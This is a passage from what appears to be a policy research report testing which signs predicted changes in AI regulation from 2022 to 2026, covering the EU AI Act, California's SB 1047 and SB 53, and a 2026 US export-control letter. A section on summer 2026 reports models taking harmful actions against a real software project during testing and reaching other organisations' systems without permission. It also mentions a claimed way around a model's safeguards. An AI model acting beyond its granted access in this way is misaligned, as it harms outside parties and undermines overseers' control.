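So far there is fairly good evidence that the companies are really alarmed, good evidence that Anthropic wants preemption, weaker evidence that OpenAI does, and little evidence of a plan to shut out rivals. Their motives may not matter much for predicting whether a window is open, since a company that stops opposing a law makes one more likely whatever its reasons. Motives matter more for predicting what the law will contain, because they show which provisions a company will give up in bargaining and which it will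 fight for.

### Whether a few companies are easier to supervise

Collingridge's dilemma suggests that a settled, concentrated industry is harder to oversee, but concentration can also help. A regulator can watch five laboratories much more closely than five hundred, put inspectors inside each one and negotiate with all of them together. The ozone treaty is the best precedent. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year.

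DuPont, however, expected to sell substitutes for the gases it was giving up. An AI company that agrees to a limit on its best models has only its existing, less capable models to sell instead.

Supervision also depends on what a few companies are willing to show. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic in October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its overall conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers, which is a reasonable motive, but legislators were left with conclusions they couldn't check. Kaplan's loss curve included three models from August, September and November that Anthropic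 hadn't released, so a regulator who looked only at products on the market would have been well behind the company's progress.

How much the government can learn about AI companies depends more on its legal powers than on how concentrated the industry is. Bank examiners routinely see confidential records because a statute lets them demand the records and requires them to keep them secret. With a similar law for AI, having few companies would be an advantage for oversight. Without one, those companies decide what the government knows, which is the "information management" that nine of Wei's experts described.

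The advantage may not last either. Lehane expects models from around the world, including downloadable ones, to approach today's frontier. If they do, more developers will be able to build a dangerous model, and supervising a handful of American companies will cover less of the risk each year. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents competition as a protection against concentrated power. An observer can track the change by recording how many developers match a fixed level of capability and how many months they trail the leader. If the lag shrinks while the HHI for sales stays high, the industry will look settled even as the chance to oversee it through a few companies disappears.

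## Test on the shocks of 2022 to 2025

Incidents, polls, calendars, draft bills, lobbying totals and market shares are worth tracking only if they would have helped an observer in the past. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and President Trump's order against state AI laws in December 2025, American and European governments tried to tighten or loosen AI rules often enough to test this. The outcomes of the eleven episodes below ranged from a failed bill to a comprehensive statute.

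Each episode is rated on the five signs, based on what an observer could have known before the outcome. A statute meets the deadline if it becomes law within 24 months of the shock, or of the proposal's introduction if there was no shock, even if its duties begin later. Four of the five post-disaster laws in the earlier table would have met this deadline. The ratings are still made in hindsight, and warning signs are easier to find in a bill that failed, so dates and vote counts are more reliable than ratings that need interpretation.

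### A year of hearings, pledges and an order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not stop. LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers’ Attention to AI* (2023) reported on 24 March that some state legislators were already calling for regulation. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

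The response in Washington moved up the outcome scale one step at a time. Step 2 came within six months of ChatGPT's release, when Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 in the first of six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Step 3 came within eight months, when the White House announced pledges from seven companies on 21 July. Step 4 came within eleven months, when President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October.

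In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect model weights, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. No authority could enforce these promises. For someone watching for a policy window, the most useful part of the document was the news that the administration was drafting an executive order, which came 101 days before the order was issued.

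The order gave over 50 federal agencies more than 100 tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of these bound only the government. But the order also used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national security, to make developers of certain powerful models report on their training and testing. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and sizes. The order therefore narrowly passes the check for binding change.

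Congress passed nothing comparable. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a framework in June 2023 and then held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts. They led to a "roadmap" in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but contained no draft legislation. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, counted 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress, of which 17 got out of committee and none became law on its own. A defence bill passed in December 2024 contained AI provisions on matters like training and biotechnology pilots, but they didn't regulate companies.

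About 11 per cent of AI bills got out of committee, roughly the usual rate, but none of the 150 became law. In the previous Congress, before ChatGPT, six of 75 AI bills had become law. If those six successes had fallen at random among all 225 bills, the chance of all six coming from the earlier Congress would be about one in 800. The comparison is rough, because the two counts come from different lists and the early laws mostly promoted research or covered the government's own use of AI, but it gives no sign that doubling the number of bills improved their chances.

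Industry conduct in 2023 gave a misleadingly favourable reading. Altman told senators that regulation was "essential" and had private meetings and a dinner with lawmakers, according to Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI?* The former Google chief Eric Schmidt, however, argued that the industry should set the boundaries itself, because nobody in government could get them right. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies the "Oversight of AI" hearings for signs of industry influence, including who got to testify. The companies supported regulation in general that year, and had little to oppose because the most ambitious plans, such as Schumer's and the one by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, were only outlines. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that within fifteen months Altman was lobbying against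 what it calls a minor safety provision. Only a company's position on a specific text should therefore count as a reading.

Britain responded with a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes that month. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach to AI after officials came to see the technology as a threat to humanity. No British statute on frontier AI followed within 24 months, so the episode scores 3.

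### Whether ChatGPT was a focusing event

ChatGPT's release met part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and most officials learned of it when the public did. But it caused no harm that day, and the early excitement was mostly about what the chatbot could do. About four months later, researchers argued in the open letter that it was a sign of danger, and that argument reached a wide audience. Specialists had also expected general-purpose models for years.

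ChatGPT wasn't a focusing event in the strict sense, although it would pass Kingdon's looser test, which includes symbols that catch on. It more closely resembles Downs's stage of alarmed discovery, because alarm and enthusiasm arrived together.

The distinction helps explain the result, because ChatGPT produced no victims who could blame a company, and the people who mobilised were mostly researchers and the developers themselves. Like the earthquake scientists in Birkland's comparison, they got a government research programme, in the form of the safety institutes. Congressional staff evidently didn't regard ChatGPT as a disaster. One told Carvão and colleagues that Congress is most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem", and that on AI it was mostly watching and waiting.

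### Brussels already had a bill

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants, for example, and none for spam filters. A model with thousands of uses didn't fit any category.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, dates the discovery of this gap to well before ChatGPT. By his account, the Future of Life Institute and others pointed it out in the August 2021 consultation. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately that November, and France took up the idea in 2022. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the provisions, so he has an interest in this version. But *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory,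 which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also reports that the European Parliament was debating general-purpose AI from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November.

Around the time of ChatGPT's release, the Council agreed that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but it left the hard questions to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to heavy lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses using their models.

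ChatGPT made that position hard to keep. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a text with specific rules for foundation models, the large models that other products run on. France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted in the autumn. Negotiators finished on 8 December after a 36-hour session, hurrying partly because 2024 was a year of European elections. New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* reports that a failure to agree would have delayed talks until after that year.

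Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it became law in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release. The duties on general-purpose models took effect a year later.

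The Act scores 5, but Europe would almost certainly have passed some AI law even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release led to the chapter on general-purpose models, or at least strengthened it. As with thalidomide, the shock changed the content of a bill that legislators were already working on.

Studies differ on how much else changed. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that attention to AI rose considerably in parliamentary debates in the EU, the United States, Singapore and Switzerland, especially attention to ethics and regulation. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research centre CAIS, describes a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer that found the Parliament's narratives about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024. Both findings can be true if members talked about AI more but in much the same way.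 Throughout, they described it as something that coordinated regulation could govern. An observer waiting for a new policy image, as in the nuclear case, would have missed the change in the law.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers to test models above certain computing power and cost thresholds before release, and let the attorney general sue over critical harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. No incident had prompted the bill, but the text was finished, and Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship. The legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by size without regard to how people used them.

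OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic said only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but that month he also signed laws requiring AI companies to label AI-generated content and disclose what data they train on. The window was therefore open for disclosure rules but closed for mandatory testing and new liability.

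Judged on that bill alone, SB 1047 scores 2 and is a false alarm. But California passed a binding law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, so the alarm was correct if the question is whether the state would pass any such law within 24 months of February 2024.

### January 2025

The end of Biden's executive order on AI was the easiest change in these years to predict. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, Trump won in November, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The platform gave about six months' notice, although the repeal depended on who won the election. A president can revoke an order without drafting a bill or building a coalition. Trump revoked this one even though 64 per cent of Republicans had supported it in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

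The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation. A week later investors concluded that China could build strong models cheaply, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The DeepSeek shock was closer to a focusing event than ChatGPT's release was, because it was sudden, did concentrated damage to investors, and surprised most officials as much as the public. The crash came after both the revocation and Trump's order of 23 January, which made American dominance in AI the government's policy, so it can't have caused either. A chronology that dated all three only to "January 2025" would make the crash look like a possible cause.

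Some people concluded from DeepSeek that American limits on chip exports had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less. Others concluded that the limits take years to have an effect and needed strengthening. Officials who could act alone moved fast. Texas banned the app from state government devices on 31 January, and other states followed within two weeks. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, a measure officials had considered before DeepSeek, and in July it reversed course. The episode scores 4 because these changes were binding, but none of them established oversight of American developers.

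Diplomatic language changed in the same months. The successor to the Bletchley summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called an "Action" summit. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that Vice President Vance announced there that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Lawfare found that the G7's summer statement on AI didn't contain the word "safety". Yet legislatures were mentioning AI more than ever while the window for tighter federal rules closed. This is a reason to record what officials say about AI as well as how often they mention it.

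### The 99 to 1 vote

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. By most signs, a window for loosening rules was open. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, the text was ready, and leaders wanted the bill passed by 4 July. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the AI provision the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the president's technology advisers backed it.

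Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving broadband money, to satisfy the Senate's rule that provisions in such a bill must concern the budget. The official who interprets the rules accepted it, so it met the procedural requirement that an observer might have expected to stop it. The Senate still removed the moratorium early on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

The opposition had built up in public. On 18 June the amendment's Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, appeared at an event with the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, according to Cantwell's statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. By the end of the month 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general had objected. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports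 that Republican critics valued their own states' AI laws and feared losing broadband grants. Knowing only which party held power, an observer would have called the window open, but following governors as well would have given about two weeks' warning that the governing party was divided.

The margin makes the dispute look more one-sided than it was. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* explains that Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during the 27-hour voting session. After that, senators had little reason to defend the original version. The budget bill passed 51 to 50 on Vance's tie-breaking vote. One more Republican defection would have defeated it, so the leaders couldn't risk keeping a provision that annoyed even a few members.

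The vote also wasn't evidence that the Senate wanted to regulate AI. American Action Forum's *The Next Phase of AI* notes that Congress passed no major AI legislation in 2025. The main exception was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrow law on intimate images enacted that May.

### State laws and the order against them

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener then rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around their emphasis on openness, without the rules that companies fought hardest in 2024. The bill requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after the veto.

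New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June. In November the industry-funded committee Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the bill in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, though its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Its duties begin in January 2027.

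California and New York both had unified Democratic governments. In research on state AI laws from 2018 to 2022, discussed on the Niskanen Center podcast, Chinnu Parinandi found that states with such governments were more likely to adopt AI laws, and that states adopted fewer when unemployment or inflation rose. Jacobson and colleagues, however, read an earlier paper by Parinandi and co-authors as showing that unified control explains little compared with those economic conditions. Parinandi also found no sign that states copied one another in that period. New York's use of California's text suggests that copying had begun by 2025, so a law in one large state may now be a leading indicator of laws in others.

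Chatbots used by children are the closest case to Birkland's sequence. Parents sued Character.AI in October 2024 and OpenAI in August 2025, after their teenage sons killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. The families testified in Congress, and in October 2025 California enacted a bill on companion chatbots that had been introduced that January. The victims were identifiable, and their parents could name a company. But legislators still chose mild remedies. According to MLex, none of the year's new state chatbot laws require risk assessments or audits, and there is a wider move towards disclosure.

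Supporters of preemption failed a second time in early December 2025, when negotiators kept it out of the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some of the broadband money that Cruz had tried to use. This move from Congress to the executive branch was venue shopping. The defeat in July was an early sign of it, and a draft of the order leaked three weeks before the signing. The order scores 4 but left every state law in force, because only Congress or a court can override one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

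### Leicht's verdict

In December 2024, after California's SB 1047 was vetoed and shortly before Trump took office, Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window ChatGPT opened had been too small for what safety advocates attempted. The California bill had left an organised opposition behind, and Biden's executive order was in danger. Europe had passed its AI Act, but doing so had used up a lot of goodwill, and the law was unpopular in the countries that mattered most for AI. Britain was the exception, since its new government had largely kept the old one's commitments.

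Leicht blamed the timing. In 2023 advocates wanted rules for dangers that mostly hadn't appeared yet, such as models that help make biological weapons. They usually hedged carefully, but officials remembered the worst scenario from short meetings and news stories. When later tests suggested that biological risks were still limited, the advocates lost credibility. Rules against future harms also impose burdens at once, without visibly improving anyone's life. Leicht thought advocates should have built up the safety institutes, which met little resistance, and saved the fight over binding rules until the risks were easier to see.

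Events over the next year support part of this. Trump revoked the order, and in June 2025 the American safety institute dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Leicht had expected the opposition to be better organised next time, and it was, through Leading the Future.

The contrary evidence comes from the states and Brussels. California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws within thirteen months of Leicht's essay. The defeat of SB 1047 helped, because Wiener learned from it which provisions he had to drop. Kingdon expected people to avoid a subject after a failed attempt, but Wiener returned to it within months. In Europe, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code of practice for general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025, though Meta refused. The EU AI Act, a binding statute, also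 created an AI Office with staff to enforce the rules, which is the kind of institution Leicht wanted.

Whether the window was large enough depends on the standard. Leicht had in mind a comprehensive law that would contain the worst risks. The window was too small everywhere for such a law, since SB 53 and RAISE mostly require companies to disclose information. On the outcome scale, it was large enough for a 5 in the EU and two states, and for a federal 4 that lasted less than fifteen months. Leicht's advice to wait also assumes that visible but survivable harms will come before catastrophic ones, and he acknowledges that the argument is weaker if they don't.

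### Whether change came in a jump

Federal policy moved in jumps, but only through executive orders. Biden's order was a large jump, and its revocation was another in the opposite direction. Almost no federal statutes covered private AI developers at either the start or the end of the period.

State lawmaking on AI grew quickly in 2024, but it was already growing before then. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counts one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The first two figures imply average growth of 74 per cent a year. At that rate, states would have passed about 85 laws in 2024, so the actual number was roughly 50 per cent above the trend. The trend is uncertain, though, because it starts from a single law, and the total includes laws on election deepfakes and many other subjects unrelated to frontier AI.

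Federal regulations that mention AI rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, and the number of agencies issuing them doubled from 21 to 42. The average per agency rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, so most of the growth came from agencies taking up the subject for the first time. Baumgartner and Jones treat this kind of spread across venues as a sign of instability. However, many of these rules may have followed from Biden's order, which had assigned tasks to dozens of agencies.

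Legislators' attention rose more steadily. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) finds that AI's share of speech in 33 parliaments rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026, or about 17 per cent a year. The share of that debate connected to work rose from 18 to 34 per cent. These figures begin after ChatGPT's release, so they don't measure the initial rise.

### Which signs moved first

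Of the five signs, the calendar and party control gave the longest warning. The European elections had a known date, the Republican platform promised the revocation six months ahead, and unified governments in Sacramento and Albany were in place before anyone drafted a bill. In eight of the eleven episodes, the people who had to approve a measure favoured it or faced a deadline. Seven of those eight reached step 4 or 5, compared with one of the other three. This is suggestive at best, because the cases are few and all well known, and SB 1047 shows that a single governor's decision can make the prediction wrong.

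Policy also changed most readily where few people had to agree. Biden's order, its revocation, the bans on DeepSeek and the December order each needed only one official. Congress, which had the most hurdles to clear, did the least. The friction model predicts this pattern, and an observer can count the hurdles in advance.

Ready proposals preceded both successes and failures, so their presence doesn't distinguish the two. Their absence was more informative, because in 2023 neither Congress nor the British government had a finished text, and neither passed a law. Public attention moved early only once, in 2023. After that, Pew's measure of concern stayed at about 50 per cent while outcomes ranged from a veto to a statute, so it can't explain why they differed. Most episodes involved no incident, including those that produced the EU's statute and both state frontier AI laws.

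Industry conduct differed between SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53, which became law. But it would have misled an observer about Brussels, where companies lobbied hard against duties that were imposed anyway, and about the moratorium, which the largest companies wanted but did not get. It also tended to change late. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, when the legislature had nearly finished. The leaked draft of Trump's December order gave about the same notice.

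In the table, "tighter" and "looser" describe how the proposal would have changed AI rules, and each reading shows whether that sign favoured the proposal.

| Episode | Incident | Public attention | Calendar and party control | Ready proposal | Industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal response to ChatGPT (tighter) | No | Rising | Mixed | No | For, in general terms | 4 in October 2023, reversed January 2025 |
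| UK response to ChatGPT (tighter) | No | Rising | Mixed | No | For voluntary testing | 3 in November 2023 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models (tighter) | No | Rising | Yes | Yes | Against | 5 in August 2024 |
| California SB 1047 (tighter) | No | Flat | Yes | Yes | Mostly against | 2, vetoed September 2024 |
| Revocation of Biden's order (looser) | No | Flat | Yes | Yes | Split | 4 in January 2025 |
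| DeepSeek (tighter, on China) | Partly | Brief spike | Yes | Partly | Split | 4 from January 2025, partly reversed in July |
| Moratorium on state laws (looser) | No | Flat | Mixed | Yes | For | 2, removed July 2025 |
| California SB 53 (tighter) | No | Flat | Yes | Yes | Split | 5 in September 2025 |
| California chatbot law (tighter) | Yes | Rising | Yes | Yes | Split | 5 in October 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (tighter) | No | Flat | Yes | Yes | Split | 5 in December 2025 |
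| Order against state laws (looser) | No | Flat | Yes | Yes | For | 4 in December 2025, no state law overridden |

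## Test on the events of 2026

At the start of 2026, federal AI policy in the United States was moving towards looser rules. President Trump's order of December 2025 had told White House advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would preempt state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Within a year, his administration had forced two of the most capable AI models off the market for almost three weeks, signed a safety accord with six companies and set up a task force on "super intelligence". Very little that an observer could see in January pointed to these actions.

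The 24-month deadline hasn't passed for any of the year's episodes, so each score below is the highest step reached by 6 December 2026, and some may still rise.

### Grok and the laws already in progress

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was the year's clearest focusing event. In the last days of December 2025, people began using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The harm was sudden and fell on identifiable people, and officials learned of it at the same time as the public. One company ran both the chatbot and X, the social network where the images spread, so there was little doubt about whom to blame.

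Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 13 January the US Senate passed by unanimous consent a bill that would let victims of such images sue, and sent it to the House. In early February the British government brought into force a law making it a crime to create intimate images of someone without their consent.

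Because Parliament had already passed that offence in 2025 and ministers only had to bring it into force, Britain went from scandal to binding change in about six weeks. An observer could have found this opportunity beforehand by listing the provisions that Parliament had passed but ministers hadn't brought into force. These are the most finished proposals available, but bill trackers often drop them because the bills have already passed.

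The scandal broke while EU legislators were already amending the AI Act, and they added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or images of child sexual abuse. Thalidomide and ChatGPT had a similar effect on earlier bills.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The amendments were mainly meant to delay the Act. Its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Duties on AI inside products that the EU already regulated, such as toys and lifts, were due a year later. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to write technical standards that companies could follow to show that they complied. The standards were late, and several governments hadn't named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

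On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready, but no later than a set date. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and on 7 May 2026 their negotiators settled on 2 December 2027 for the first group of duties, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for the second, a delay of 12 months. The duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place.

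This was a scheduled window of the kind Howlett described. Without a deal, the duties would have begun in August 2026 with no standards to follow, which put pressure even on legislators who disliked the delay. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year pause. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because the late standards gave the Act's supporters a separate reason to accept a delay.

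In spring 2025, about a year before the deal, the standards bodies acknowledged that their work would run into 2026. A law that depends on unfinished technical work can be reopened when that work slips, so progress on the standards was a better leading indicator than any news about AI harms. The amendments tightened one part of the Act and loosened another, so the table below scores the two changes separately.

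### The June order

The change in Washington began with a dispute over military use. In February, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute recounts that Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to be given that label. The government was punishing a developer for restricting its own product, which is not oversight in the usual sense, but it showed that the administration would use strong powers against an AI company.

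The White House's recommendations to Congress that spring still opposed creating any new body to regulate AI, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* traces the administration's change of mind to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. Mythos had harmed nobody, but officials could reasonably see it as a sign of greater harm to come, which is enough to meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It also raised a security problem, and the administration already considered security the government's job.

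By May the White House had a draft order. Officials postponed the signing while they argued about how far the order should go, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026). Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), so the leak gave eleven days' warning.

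Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it compulsory.

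### The letter ten days later

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

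The department probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a regulation needs. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal difficulty is that someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself, and export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign access to American online software. In January the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented.

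The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reported that a senior official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the controls.

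About two weeks after the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

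The letter was the year's strongest federal action against an AI developer, and none of the five signs predicted it. It needed no bill, hearing or majority, and the order signed ten days before had ruled out compulsory licensing. An observer could have known that the department had the power and that the administration was hostile to Anthropic, but neither fact indicated when the department would act. For actions that one official can take alone, a list of existing powers and who holds them is probably more useful than a bill tracker. Those people were also changing. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI and another adviser was about to leave, while Lutnick's influence grew.

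### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

The June order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 September the non-profit Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit to obtain information about the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the case. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, also used the phrase "de facto licensing system" and pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

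The case for the phrase "licensing by threat" rests on what happened in June. Anthropic turned down a government request and lost two products for 19 days. Two weeks into that period, OpenAI agreed to limit a release. Any developer would conclude that the voluntary process was safer than refusing. Against the phrase, section 3(c) is explicit, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. A licensing system applies the same test to every company, whereas in June the government singled out one company that it was already fighting in court. The phrase is fair, but two cases in one month are too few to show how the government will treat the next company that refuses.

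On the outcome scale, the order scores 4 without binding developers, and the letter, which was binding for 19 days, also scores 4. The secret framework is harder to score because outsiders can't check what it requires.

What companies wanted also changed in June. Some people in the industry had begun to miss the Biden administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product on a Friday evening has a practical reason to want a statute with a defined process. That is another possible motive for companies' requests for federal rules in September, besides alarm, preemption and keeping out rivals.

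### Test incidents over the summer

In July, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model with internet access, the model took harmful actions against a real software project. The institute found that no damage resulted and published its investigation in October. An observer in July therefore couldn't have taken full account of the incident.

Other disclosures came sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own. None was strictly a focusing event, since the developers usually knew about the incidents first. But the disclosures gave officials a specific fault to respond to, as Representative Subramanyam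 did in August with the FRONTIER Act.

### September in Congress

In the first half of September, the heads of leading AI companies publicly warned that their technology was becoming dangerous and asked the government to act. Some warnings were about national security and others about human extinction. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's pause made the warnings more credible.

For a few days Congress looked ready to respond. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely vehicle for action that year. On 14 September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that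 the talks could advance that week and that OpenAI was their strongest supporter.

On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) collected the views of the leaders who control the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and should slow down themselves if they wanted to. Trump had posted the day before that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, wasn't sure his own bill with Amy Klobuchar would get any traction. John Barrasso, the majority whip, who counts votes, didn't expect any proposal to be ready for a vote. Several senators said Republicans had barely discussed AI regulation at that day's policy lunch.

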